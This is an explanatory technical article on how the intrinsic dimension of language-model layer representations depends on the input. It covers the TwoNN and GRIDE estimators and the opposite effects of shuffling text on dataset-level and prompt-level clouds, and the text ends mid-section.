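# How the Intrinsic Dimension of a Network's Layers Depends on Its Input

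## What is measured: the dimension of a layer's representations

Each layer of a neural network represents an input as a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. A set of inputs therefore becomes a cloud of points at each layer, and the cloud rarely fills the space. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions needed to describe it locally. In large language models, the intrinsic dimension is at least a hundred times smaller than the number of coordinates. It usually rises to a peak in the early or middle layers and then falls. To find out what the peak reflects, researchers have shuffled words, lengthened prompts, switched genre or language, and altered images.

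### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model is a network that splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. It first assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The models discussed here are transformers, in which every layer updates each token's vector in two steps. Attention adds information from the vectors of other tokens, and a small feed-forward network then updates each vector separately. A token's vector after a layer's updates is its hidden state at that layer. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five openly available models (OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral) with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters each. All five have 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers.

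In these models, attention lets a token's hidden state depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "The cat sat on the mat", the hidden state of "cat" is the same whatever words come after it. So only the last token's hidden state can carry information about the whole text. Cheng and colleagues give this as their reason for using the last token to represent the text, and add that it is also the only token whose final hidden state the model uses to predict what comes next.

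### Two ways to build a cloud

A cloud needs many points, and there are two obvious places to get them.

One way to build a point cloud for a layer is to run many texts through the model and keep one point per text, the hidden state of its last token. This gives the dataset-level cloud. Cheng and colleagues drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three corpora: a collection of novels, a set of Wikipedia articles, and the Pile, a large mixture of web pages, code, books and research papers. Sequences could end mid-sentence. They split each corpus's 50,000 sequences into five groups of 10,000 and measured the groups separately, which gave five clouds per layer for each corpus. They got very similar results when they repeated part of the work with 128-token sequences.

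The other way is to take one long text and keep every token, which gives the prompt-level cloud. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, did this with 2,244 documents from the Pile, each cut to its first 1,024 tokens. Each document gave a cloud of 1,024 points at every layer, and they averaged the resulting profiles. They wanted at least about 500 tokens per prompt because the estimate is unreliable with fewer. They were motivated by mathematical work that treats the tokens of a prompt as interacting particles. In that work, what happens to a token in the next layer depends on its own hidden state and on the distribution of all the tokens' hidden states. That distribution is the prompt-level cloud, and a cloud of last tokens contains no information about it.

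The dataset-level and prompt-level clouds can come from the same model, layer and even corpus and still be quite different. In the dataset-level cloud, two points are close together when the network represents the ends of two separate texts similarly. In a prompt-level cloud, neighbouring points are two positions in the same document, and they can depend on very different amounts of context, since the tenth token's hidden state draws on ten tokens and the thousandth's on a thousand. "The intrinsic dimension of layer 12" is therefore ambiguous unless the cloud is specified, and shuffling the text lowers the peak in intrinsic dimension for one cloud but raises it for the other.

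### Estimating intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

Each point on a rolled-up sheet of paper has three coordinates in the room, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet, so the sheet has intrinsic dimension 2. We don't know whether a cloud of hidden states lies on a similar surface, or what shape that surface would have, so we have to estimate the cloud's dimension from the distances between points.

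Most later work builds on the two-nearest-neighbour estimator, TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). For each point, TwoNN takes the distance r₁ to the nearest neighbour and the distance r₂ to the second nearest, and computes the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, which is at least 1. The derivation assumes that near the point the cloud has d dimensions and the other points lie at random with a constant density ρ.

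The ball that reaches out to the nearest neighbour has volume v₁ = ω·r₁^d, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The shell between the first and second neighbours has volume v₂ = ω·(r₂^d − r₁^d). For randomly placed points, v₁ and v₂ are independent draws from the same exponential distribution with rate ρ, much like the waiting times between events that happen at random. Let R = v₂/v₁. The chance that R exceeds some value x works out at 1/(1 + x), and ρ has dropped out. So has ω, because

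R = (r₂^d − r₁^d)/r₁^d = μ^d − 1.

The chance that μ exceeds a value m is then the chance that R exceeds m^d − 1, which is m^(−d). Written as a cumulative distribution, the probability that the ratio is at most μ is

F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d).

The density has cancelled, so d is the only unknown left. This is convenient because real point clouds are denser in some regions than in others. The derivation needs the density to be constant around each point only as far out as its second neighbour.

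Setting F(μ) = 1/2 gives the median ratio, μ = 2^(1/d). On a flat sheet (d = 2), the second neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as the first. The median ratio is about 1.072 for d = 10 and about 1.017 for d = 40. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) gives the inverse relation, d = log 2 / log μ, as the estimate one would make from a single observed ratio. High dimensions are hard to measure because all of a point's neighbours are at almost the same distance, so a small change in the ratio has a large effect on the estimate. A change of 0.001 in the ratio moves the estimate by a little over 0.1 near d = 10, but by more than 2 near d = 40.

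The formula can be rearranged as −log(1 − F(μ)) = d·log μ, a straight line through the origin with slope d, so d can be estimated by fitting a line to the ratios from the whole cloud. Facco and colleagues sort the ratios, use each one's rank to estimate F, and plot the two sides against each other. Before fitting the line, they discard the largest 10% of the ratios, because a few isolated points with a very distant second neighbour can tilt it badly. On 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, the slope was 6.05 with every ratio included and 22.16 without the top tenth. The same trimming hardly mattered on a 14-dimensional cube (14.09 against 13.91), and on a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions the method gave 2.01 either way. These are easy test cases, though. Hadfield reports that TwoNN's estimates are too low on his synthetic data of known dimension, and remarks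 that this seems to be well known.

### GRIDE and the neighbourhood scale

TwoNN uses only each point's two nearest neighbours, and at that scale noise can dominate the estimate. A sheet of paper is two-dimensional from a distance but a three-dimensional mat of fibres under a microscope. Similarly, a cloud of points that is two-dimensional at large scales can have many more dimensions at the distance between nearest neighbours if every point is randomly displaced a little. Collecting more data makes this worse because the neighbours get closer together.

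The remedy is to use more distant neighbours. Facco and colleagues discarded points at random, so that the nearest neighbours of the remaining points were farther away. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) introduces GRIDE, which keeps all the points and takes the ratio of the distance to the 2k-th neighbour to the distance to the k-th. With k = 32, for example, it compares the distances to the 64th and 32nd neighbours. The number k sets the scale of the neighbourhood.

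The derivation follows the same route as before. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, sets it out step by step. Take the ball out to the k-th neighbour, which consists of k successive volumes of the kind described above, and the thick shell from the k-th neighbour to the 2k-th, which consists of k more. The ratio of shell to ball is again μ^d − 1, where μ is now r₂ₖ/rₖ. Each of the two volumes is a sum of k independent exponential draws, and working out the distribution of their ratio gives the probability density

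f(μ) = d·(μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k,k)·μ^((2k−1)d+1)],

where B is the beta function, here just a constant that makes the total probability 1. With k = 1 this shrinks to d·μ^(−d−1), the density that belongs to TwoNN. For larger k there is no neat formula for the best d, but the likelihood (the probability of the observed ratios, taken as a function of d) has a single maximum, and a computer finds it in a fraction of a second. A larger k also narrows the spread of the ratios, so that the distributions for different values of d overlap less and are easier to tell apart.

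Denti and colleagues show the effect of scale with 5,000 points along a spiral in three-dimensional space. One variable fixes the position along the spiral, so the true dimension is 1, but they added random noise to all three coordinates.

| Method | Points used | Estimate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TwoNN | all 5,000 | 2.99 | 2.91 to 3.08 |
| TwoNN after discarding points | 5 | 1.71 | 0.69 to 4.37 |
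| GRIDE, 2nd and 4th neighbours | all 5,000 | 3.01 | 2.95 to 3.07 |
| GRIDE, 100th and 200th | all 5,000 | 2.70 | 2.69 to 2.71 |
| GRIDE, 250th and 500th | all 5,000 | 1.560 | 1.557 to 1.562 |
| GRIDE, 750th and 1,500th | all 5,000 | 0.997 | 0.996 to 0.998 |

Discarding points lowers the TwoNN estimate, but with only five points left the interval is very wide. The intervals computed from all 5,000 points are narrow, and all but the last lie well away from 1. They measure sampling error at a given scale and don't show whether that scale is wrong.

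GRIDE needs the density to be roughly constant, and the cloud roughly flat, as far as the 2k-th neighbour, but a wide neighbourhood includes bends, edges and changes of density. On uniform cubes of up to 10 dimensions, with 10,000 points each, Denti and colleagues found that the estimates fell as the neighbourhoods grew and approached 1 once the neighbourhoods covered the whole dataset. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification*, a 2024 paper on choosing k separately for each point, describes the choice as a trade-off between robustness to noise and uniform density, with TwoNN at the extreme where the density is most likely to be uniform.

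The usual compromise is to compute the estimate for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and look for a plateau, a range of k over which the estimate barely changes. Cheng and colleagues did this by eye for every combination of model and corpus. On ordinary text they chose values between 16 and 128, most often 32, and halving or doubling k preserved the shape of the profiles and changed the values very little. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) follows the same procedure. Viswanathan and colleagues, with only 1,024 points in a cloud, used the second and fourth neighbours. As a share of the cloud, this is similar to using the 32nd and 64th neighbours among 10,000 points, since 4 out of 1,024 is about 0.4% and 64 out of 10,000 is about 0.6%. Viswanathan and colleagues also tried two other estimators, one built on the shapes of small simplices and one on a wider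 set of distances, and got qualitatively similar results.

Intrinsic dimension can therefore be estimated at 12 in one study and 20 in another simply because the studies used different scales or numbers of points. Comparisons within one study, with the same estimator and the same number of points, are much safer, even if the common estimators do not recover a representation's true dimension, as Schulte (2026) argues in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*.

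### Linear dimension

A different family of measures ignores curvature and counts straight directions. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a cloud varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which it varies most, and so on. The variance along each such direction is an eigenvalue λ of the cloud's covariance matrix. Two summaries of the eigenvalues are common. The 99% component count is the smallest number of directions, taken from the largest variance down, that together hold 99% of the total variance. The participation ratio is

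(λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ).

If the variance is equal over ten directions and zero elsewhere, the participation ratio and the component count are both exactly 10. With unequal variances, the two measures can differ widely. For example, a cloud with one direction of variance 100 and 99 directions of variance 1 has a participation ratio of 199²/10,099, or about 3.9, but it takes 99 components to reach 99% of the variance. The participation ratio depends mostly on the few dominant directions, while the component count depends on the many small ones.

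Neither measure has to agree with the intrinsic dimension. A wire bent back and forth through 50 directions has intrinsic dimension 1 and a large linear dimension. A change of input may therefore bend a cloud into new directions, raising its linear dimension, without raising its intrinsic dimension, or the reverse. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) report that in their experiments intrinsic dimension followed the meaning of sentences, while linear dimension followed more superficial features of how the sentences were put together.

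### The ordinary profile

On ordinary text, Cheng and colleagues found that dataset-level clouds have an intrinsic dimension of order 10 in a space of 4,096 dimensions, at every layer of all five models. The dimension has a clear peak that starts around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where the peak runs from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second rise near the last layers is lower than the first in every model but OLMo, where it is as high. The height of the peak varies with the corpus (the novels gave lower values than the Pile or Wikipedia in every model), but the peak begins at almost the same layer for each corpus. Two other Pythia models, with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, also have the peak, and it is higher in the larger model. Viswanathan and colleagues also found an early-to-middle peak in their prompt-level clouds, so the general shape is the same for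 both kinds of cloud.

### Surprisal, shuffling and the reason to change the input

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. The average surprisal over a text's tokens, also called the next-token cross-entropy, measures how badly the model predicts the text. Papers on language models often report perplexity, which is the exponential of this average.

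Shuffling puts the tokens of a text in random order, which preserves word frequencies but destroys most or all of the grammar and meaning. Cheng and colleagues shuffled each whole corpus before cutting it into sequences of 20 tokens, so the tokens in one sequence may come from 20 different parts of the corpus. Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled within each prompt, so a shuffled physics article keeps all of its physics vocabulary, and a reader could probably guess the subject. They also varied the degree of shuffling by cutting the prompt into blocks of 256, 64, 16, 4 or 1 tokens and permuting the blocks. The longer blocks leave whole sentences intact.

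Cheng and colleagues found no peak when they ran ordinary text through an untrained Pythia, so the transformer architecture alone does not produce it. Over training, the profile grew higher and more sharply peaked. The peak therefore comes from something the network learned, but a profile on ordinary text cannot show whether it depends on the text's range of words, syntax, topic, predictability, or something else. Changing the input while keeping the network fixed can separate some of these. If two sets of texts differ in one property and their dimensions differ at layer 10, the geometry of layer 10 depends on that property or on something that varies with it. If their dimensions already differ at layer 1, the difference may come mostly from the tokens themselves rather than from the network's processing.

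It is hard to make texts that differ in only one respect. Shuffling a text removes its grammar and meaning and also makes it far harder to predict, so any of the three could explain a change in the peak. Surprisal at least measures the loss of predictability.

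## Shuffling a corpus lowers the middle-layer peak

### How the shuffle works

Cheng and colleagues ran their five models on ordinary text from BookCorpus (novels), WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and the Pile, and then on shuffled versions of the same three corpora. They shuffled each corpus before cutting it into sequences, so a single sequence can mix unrelated sources. For example, if a corpus contains a novel about a sea voyage and another about a trial, one shuffled sequence might contain "the", a comma, "anchor", "she", "jury" and the second half of "unlikely", each from a different chapter or book. The rest of the procedure stayed the same.

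Shuffling a corpus doesn't change how often each token appears. If "the" makes up 5% of the corpus, about 500 of every 10,000 sequences will end in "the" in both the shuffled and ordinary versions, because ordinary sequences can stop anywhere in a sentence. The two clouds therefore start with the same mix of last tokens. Before the first layer, a vector depends only on the token and its position, which is always the twentieth, so shuffling doesn't change the cloud at that point. Any later difference must come from how the network processes the nineteen preceding tokens.

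Besides grammar and meaning, those nineteen tokens lose their shared topic, stock phrases such as "as well as", and any word that the tokenizer had split into several pieces. Each token in a shuffled corpus is effectively an independent draw, so the best possible prediction of the next token ignores the context and gives every token a probability equal to its overall frequency. A model trained on ordinary text will usually do worse than this, because it will rely on patterns that shuffling has removed.

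### The result

The intrinsic dimension stays low through all the layers when the text is shuffled. It differs from that of ordinary text in the middle layers, where ordinary text has its peak.

Cheng and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no table of peak heights, so they report no exact size for the drop. They also differ from passage to passage on whether a small peak remains. In the introduction they call the peak "significantly reduced", in a later passage they describe an absence of peaks, and in an appendix they compare the ordinary peaks on BookCorpus with "the corresponding shuffled ID peaks". The safest reading is that shuffling leaves at most a small peak.

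The drop is too large to be sampling noise. The curves have bands of two standard deviations, which are very narrow for shuffled text because different groups of shuffled sequences gave almost the same profile. Even on BookCorpus, where ordinary text has its lowest peaks, those peaks are well above the shuffled ones.

Other work supports parts of the result. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) repeated the ordinary-text measurement on 50,000 WikiText sequences of 100 words, each starting at the beginning of a sentence, and used TwoNN in place of GRIDE. Every model had a peak in its middle layers, and OLMo, Pythia and Qwen (a model family that Cheng and colleagues did not test) had a second one near the end. The peak for ordinary text therefore doesn't depend on 20-token fragments or on GRIDE. Lee and colleagues found that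 shuffling the words of constructed sentences also collapses the intrinsic dimension of last-token clouds to a low range, although it raises their linear dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues found the opposite for intrinsic dimension, but they measured it across the tokens of a single prompt.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the peak depends on the network doing meaningful linguistic processing, citing as evidence classifiers trained on the hidden states and comparisons of neighbourhoods between layers. The shuffling experiment alone supports only the weaker claim that the peak depends on some kind of order in the text.

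### Different neighbourhood scales for ordinary and shuffled text

The estimates for ordinary and shuffled text often use different neighbourhood scales, meaning different values of GRIDE's k. Cheng and colleagues used a single k for all the layers of a given model and corpus, but chose it again for the shuffled version. They chose k by eye from plots, and show one of these plots, for Pythia on one group of sequences from the Pile. In that plot, the estimates for all the plotted layers level off over a common range of k, and they settled on k = 32.

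| Model | BookCorpus, ordinary / shuffled | The Pile, ordinary / shuffled | WikiText, ordinary / shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 32 / 128 | 64 / 128 | 64 / 16 |
| Mistral | 64 / 128 | 128 / 256 | 64 / 32 |
| OLMo | 32 / 8 | 32 / 128 | 32 / 16 |
| OPT | 16 / 16 | 32 / 16 | 16 / 16 |
| Pythia | 32 / 32 | 32 / 64 | 32 / 16 |

Only three of the fifteen pairs use the same k for the original and shuffled text. The shuffled text has the larger k in six pairs and the smaller k in the other six. At one extreme, the estimate for Mistral on the shuffled Pile compares the 256th and 512th neighbours, and the nearest 512 neighbours make up about 5% of the cloud. At the other, the estimate for OLMo on shuffled BookCorpus compares the 8th and 16th, and the nearest 16 make up less than 0.2%.

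It makes sense to choose k separately for each condition because two clouds can differ in density and noise. Their plateaus can then fall at different values of k, and using the same k for both could put one of them off its plateau. But choosing k by eye in each condition could also create or hide a difference between conditions.

A larger k usually gives a lower estimate, as it did on the noisy spiral and the uniform cubes that Denti and colleagues used, so a larger k for shuffled text could produce part of the drop. This is a concern on the Pile, where four of the five models have a larger k for shuffled text. On WikiText the same four models have a smaller k for shuffled text, which would tend to raise the shuffled estimates and make the drop look smaller than it is. The main published curves average over the three corpora, so the two biases would partly cancel. OPT is the clearest case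 because its k for shuffled text is never larger than its k for ordinary text. Its peak also disappears, so the choice of scale is an unlikely explanation there.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of halving and doubling k, but they show one panel per model and do not mention shuffled text, so the test seems to cover only ordinary text. It also changes k by only a factor of two. The two values of k differ by that factor in eight of the twelve mismatched pairs, but by a factor of four in the remaining pairs: Llama on BookCorpus and WikiText, and OLMo on BookCorpus and the Pile. A more convincing check would plot the estimate against k for the ordinary and shuffled clouds at the same layer, to show whether the shuffled curve is lower over the whole range.

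Their repeat with 128-token sequences covered only Pythia and OPT on the Pile, and here too there is no mention of the shuffled corpora.

At least on ordinary text, the early rise in intrinsic dimension doesn't depend on a scale picked by eye. Schulte ran 10,000 WikiText prompts through Llama 3.1, Mistral and Pythia and averaged GRIDE's estimates over six scales, from k = 1 to k = 32. The averages still rose in the early layers of all three models.

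Schulte also argues that this rise cannot be a rise in the true dimension. In d dimensions, halving a small distance r divides the share of the data within r of a point by about 2^d. The pointwise dimension is the value of d that this rate gives as r shrinks to zero. Now suppose that a layer never stretches a distance by more than a fixed factor L. Everything within r of the point then lands within L·r of the point's image, so the ball of radius L·r around the image holds at least as much of the data as the original ball did. The share around the image therefore cannot shrink faster than the share around the original point, so the dimension cannot rise. Schulte argues that almost all network layers limit stretching in this way.

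If this is right, the peak reflects how 10,000 points are spaced at the distances an estimator can resolve. The shuffling result is still valid as a comparison, since the same network and the same kind of estimate give different values for the two kinds of text. But it wouldn't show that the network uses fewer independent variables at layer 10 when the text is shuffled.

### Untrained networks and training checkpoints

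Shuffling removes the text's structure without changing the network. The reverse control is the untrained Pythia, which showed no peak on ordinary text. The peak therefore seems to require both a trained network and structured text.

Cheng and colleagues followed Pythia through training because its developers had published intermediate versions, from step 512 to the final step, 143,000. The profile is quite flat at step 512. The peak then grows while the dimension at the first layer stays the same, and the profile settles between steps 16,000 and 64,000, less than halfway through training. The scale also varies, with k = 4 at step 512 on the Pile and WikiText and k = 32 at most later steps. A smaller k normally raises the estimate, so it probably doesn't explain the low early profile.

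*Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a paper on models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, also found similar timing. It used TwoNN on a series of checkpoints from a model with 8 billion parameters. The rise and fall in intrinsic dimension with depth was already visible at an early checkpoint and lasted through training.

Cheng and colleagues point out that untrained networks and shuffled text both make the next token unpredictable, since an untrained network has no basis for a prediction and shuffled text has no pattern to exploit. The peak might therefore be associated with successful prediction in general, rather than with grammar or meaning in particular. To see whether the association also holds for trained networks on ordinary text, they compared average surprisal with the intrinsic-dimension profile for all fifteen combinations of model and corpus.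 Lower surprisal was weakly associated with a higher peak (Spearman rank correlation −0.46, p = 0.09) and more strongly associated with an earlier one (0.65, p = 0.01).

Both correlations are rough evidence. They rest on only fifteen points, which are not independent because they come from just five models and three corpora. The weaker correlation is more relevant to shuffling, because shuffling changes the height of the peak. Surprisal differs much less between ordinary corpora than between ordinary and shuffled text, so a weak correlation among ordinary corpora doesn't settle whether unpredictability explains the drop.

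### Shuffled tokens are not uniformly random tokens

Cheng and colleagues at one point describe their shuffled corpora as "random text", but the phrase can also mean text made by picking every token from the model's vocabulary with equal probability. Shuffled text is mostly common words and punctuation in the wrong order, whereas uniformly random text is mostly rare tokens, because most entries in a vocabulary are rare. These include pieces of unusual words, fragments of code, and characters from other scripts.

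Shuffling a corpus preserves its token frequencies, so shuffled text is a better control than uniformly random tokens for the question that Cheng and colleagues asked. Among the last tokens of 10,000 uniformly random sequences from a 50,000-token vocabulary, about four in five would appear only once. In shuffled text, hundreds of sequences end in "the", and hundreds more end in a comma or a full stop. The two clouds of last tokens would therefore differ before the first layer, and comparing uniformly random tokens with ordinary text would mix the effect of lost structure with the effect of changed token frequencies.

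No one seems to have published a measurement of intrinsic dimension on a dataset-level cloud of uniformly random tokens. The closest work compares nearest neighbours instead. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) generated 2,048 strings of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks chosen uniformly at random, and compared the nearest neighbours that different models gave each string at each layer. On web text, the layers that agree best across models are at similar depths, but this pattern disappeared on the random strings. Early and late layers all resembled one another regardless of depth, while the middle layers of different models disagreed.

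The agreement arises because early and late layers tend to place two random strings close together when their last few characters match. Middle layers don't do this, and the paper suggests that they may respond less to superficial features and so produce less structured representations when the input contains nothing else. This fits with the idea that the middle layers depend on structure in the text, but the evidence is indirect, because the strings were made of random characters, which a tokenizer then groups into tokens, and because a string's nearest neighbours can change whether or not the dimension does.

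Two further studies did use random tokens, but they measured the spread of the tokens within one prompt. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) drew tokens uniformly from the vocabulary of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and found that they raised prompt entropy, which is higher when a prompt's hidden states are spread more evenly over many directions. *Layer by Layer* (2025) ran the same kind of test on the same model and found the increase mainly in the first few layers. Prompt entropy is closer to linear dimension than to intrinsic dimension, and a measurement within one prompt can't establish how the intrinsic dimension of a dataset-level cloud would change.

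## Shuffling a single prompt raises the peak

Shuffling a corpus lowers the peak of the dataset-level cloud, but when Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens within a single prompt and used every token as a point, the peak rose. They also found that a prompt tends to have a higher intrinsic dimension when the model predicts it badly, though their explanation for this link only partly works.

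### Shuffling by degrees

The 2,244 Pile prompts are the documents with at least 1,024 tokens in every model's tokenizer, out of a sample of 10,000. Viswanathan and colleagues ran them through Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. They label the degree of block shuffling S. Each block has 1024/4^S tokens, so S = 0 is the original prompt and S = 5 permutes single tokens.

Shuffling a prompt, like shuffling a corpus, leaves the cloud before the first layer unchanged in Llama, Mistral and Pythia, because these models only bring in position during attention. (OPT adds position information at the start, so its starting cloud does change.)

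They compared 50 shuffled prompts with the originals, using two scores that equal 1 for identical texts. BLEU, which comes from machine translation research, measures how many short runs of words, usually up to four long, the two texts share. BERTScore matches each word in one text to the most similar word in the other, judging similarity by vectors from a language model. BLEU was 0.99 for blocks of 256 tokens and 0.86 for blocks of 16, but fell to 0.42 for blocks of four and 0.03 for single tokens. BERTScore fell more evenly over the same block sizes, from 0.90 to 0.86, 0.81 and 0.76.

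BLEU stays high for so long because shuffling blocks keeps the short runs of tokens inside them intact. Of the 16 runs of four tokens that start in a 16-token block, 13 lie entirely within it. In a four-token block, only one of the four does. BERTScore never falls far, probably because a shuffled prompt still contains all the original words, so most of them have a close match. Neither score measures whether the text makes sense. A research paper cut into four blocks and rearranged can have a BLEU of 0.99 and still be hard to follow.

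Viswanathan and colleagues tested all six degrees of shuffling on one prompt, a research paper from the Pile, in Llama. The intrinsic dimension peaked in the early to middle layers every time, and the peak grew higher as the degree of shuffling, S, increased. For the average over all 2,244 prompts, they compared only unshuffled and fully shuffled text, and the peak was higher for the fully shuffled text. So there is good evidence that full shuffling raises the peak, but less evidence that the peak rises steadily with the degree of shuffling.

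The rise doesn't seem to be specific to Llama or to GRIDE. Llama, Mistral and Pythia behaved similarly on six randomly chosen prompts, with each shuffled profile averaged over 20 permutations. The two other estimators, which used 10 and 20 neighbours around each token, gave the same trend in Llama.

### Is the neighbourhood small enough?

All these estimators assume that the density is roughly uniform around each token, which is a strong assumption for a cloud of only 1,024 points. Viswanathan and colleagues tested it on six prompts and found that the density was typically constant out to about the twentieth neighbour, well beyond the fourth neighbour that their main estimates use.

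They also made TwoNN's straight-line plot for one prompt. The points did fall on a line for the first and second neighbours, but not for the second and fourth, and they suggest that a more sophisticated test is needed. However, a straight line was never to be expected there. For the second and fourth neighbours, GRIDE's density formula gives

1 − F(μ) = 3μ^(−2d) − 2μ^(−3d),

which is a curve on this plot even when the density is perfectly uniform.

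An earlier version of the paper reports more worrying evidence from each token's two nearest neighbours at layer 10 of Llama, near the peak. In shuffled prompts, the distances to the two neighbours are more nearly equal, which raises the estimate. The angle between the directions to the two neighbours is also closer to 60° than in the original prompts, so the token and its neighbours are closer to forming an equilateral triangle.

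If the density were uniform out to the second neighbour, the directions to the two neighbours would be unrelated, and the angle between them would average 90° in any dimension. An average near 60° is typical of a cloud whose points are all about equally far apart, as happens when a modest number of points is scattered over many dimensions. The estimates for shuffled prompts may therefore reflect the shape of the whole cloud as well as its local dimension. Shuffled and ordinary prompts still differ, but it is hard to say by how many dimensions.

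The same version also reports how many of a token's two nearest neighbours stay the same across layers. Around the peak, where the dimension of shuffled and ordinary prompts differs, tokens in shuffled prompts keep fewer of these neighbours, so the network rearranges the tokens more. Away from the peak, the two kinds of prompt are similar.

### Replacing words with random ones

Viswanathan and colleagues also tried a less drastic disruption. They replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in WikiText prompts with random, unrelated ones, in steps of 10%, then measured the prompt-level cloud in Llama at three neighbourhood scales.

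At every scale, the intrinsic dimension averaged over all layers rose with the share of random words. Replacing 10% of the words was enough to separate the damaged prompts clearly from the intact ones. Within individual layers, the rise typically levelled off once 40% to 60% of the words were random. The gaps between intact and damaged prompts were largest in layers 3 to 9 and 19 to 29.

They conclude that the dimension changes gradually with the text's coherence, rather than only separating normal text from abnormal text. The levelling off fits this, because the context disappears well before every word has been replaced. If 10% of the words are random, a run of five words has a 59% chance of being intact. At 50%, the chance is only 3%, so replacing more words destroys little additional context.

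The experiment separates meaning from grammar less well. Viswanathan and colleagues say that replacing words keeps the syntactic structure intact, but this is only plausible when few words change. If "candle" replaces "flows" in "The river flows north", the sentence loses its verb. At 100% replacement, no original words remain to preserve the syntax.

Replacing words at random also makes a prompt's tokens more varied. An ordinary page repeats "the" and "of" dozens of times, while words drawn at random from a large list seldom repeat. This added variety alone could raise the dimension. It can't be the whole explanation, because shuffling a prompt keeps its tokens and still raises the peak. But it could account for part of the increase in the replacement experiment, including the quick rise at 10% replacement.

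### The correlation with surprisal

Both kinds of damage make a text harder to predict. To see whether predictability is also related to intrinsic dimension in undamaged text, Viswanathan and colleagues computed the average surprisal of each of the 2,244 original prompts and, at each layer, correlated it with the logarithm of the prompt's intrinsic dimension.

The correlation was positive in all four models and strong around the peak. In OPT, the Spearman rank correlation reached 0.69 with the first and second neighbours and 0.73 with the fourth and eighth. The correlation was already present in the early layers, although the model makes its prediction only after the last one. Cheng and colleagues had found a weak negative correlation between surprisal and the peak height of dataset-level clouds.

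The prompt-level result rests on 2,244 points instead of 15. But the Pile mixes many kinds of document, and some may be both easy to predict and low-dimensional for a shared reason. For example, a long table or a standard software licence repeats the same few tokens in the same patterns, which could cause both properties without either affecting the other. The shuffling experiment helps here because it keeps a prompt's tokens the same but makes them harder to predict.

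Viswanathan and colleagues explain the correlation by starting at the last layer and working towards the prediction. The model multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities:

p_v = e^(z_v) / Σ_w e^(z_w),

where z_v is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p_v log p_v, is the contextual entropy. It is the surprisal the model would have on average if the next token really came from its own predicted distribution. A confident prediction has low contextual entropy, and one spread over many tokens has high contextual entropy.

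The explanation then has three steps, which they checked in Llama:

- Multiplying by a matrix can stretch a cloud but normally doesn't remove any of its directions, so the dimension of the logits should follow that of the last layer. Across prompts, the correlation between the logarithms of the two is 0.98.
- Prompts whose logits have a higher dimension have a higher contextual entropy on average, with a correlation of 0.6.
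- Averaged over 1,024 tokens, contextual entropy is almost equal to surprisal.

An earlier version of the paper gave 0.96 and 0.43 for the two correlations. In both versions, the correlation between the logits and the entropy is the weaker one. A correlation of 0.6 accounts for 36% of the variance between prompts, and a correlation of 0.43 accounts for 18%.

The third step also requires the model's confidence to match its accuracy. Viswanathan and colleagues checked this on ordinary documents, where it is roughly true. On shuffled text, a model will often give high probability to the usual continuation of a phrase and be wrong, so its surprisal should exceed its contextual entropy. The explanation therefore fits the correlation among ordinary prompts better than it fits the effect of shuffling.

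It also starts at the last layer, while the peak is much earlier. To connect the two, Viswanathan and colleagues show that a prompt's dimension at one layer correlates strongly with its dimension at the next layer, and also with its dimension at the last. They then use the tuned lens to test whether dimension and entropy are correlated inside the network. The tuned lens trains a simple map for each layer that turns its hidden states into a provisional prediction of the next token. If higher dimension generally means less certain prediction, each layer's dimension should correlate positively with the entropy of its provisional predictions.

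The correlation was above 0.5 from the early layers onwards in three sizes of GPT-2, an older model family, and from the middle layers onwards in Pythia models from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But in Llama and OPT it wasn't positive until the late layers, and in Llama it was about −0.5 around layer 20. Viswanathan and colleagues don't explain the negative correlation.

In Llama, then, the dimension near the peak correlates with the surprisal of the final prediction. This seems to be because some property of the text, such as how much the earlier tokens help predict the later ones, affects both, rather than because a high-dimensional cloud already encodes an uncertain prediction at that depth.

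### Why entropy could grow with dimension

The explanation is weakest where it connects the dimension of the logits to the entropy of the prediction. Viswanathan and colleagues support this connection with two simplified cases that they can calculate.

In the neater one, only D tokens can come next, and their probabilities p₁, …, p_D are equally likely to be any D non-negative numbers that add up to 1. These sets of numbers form a simplex with D − 1 dimensions, which is a line segment for D = 2 and a triangle for D = 3. We want the average entropy over this simplex.

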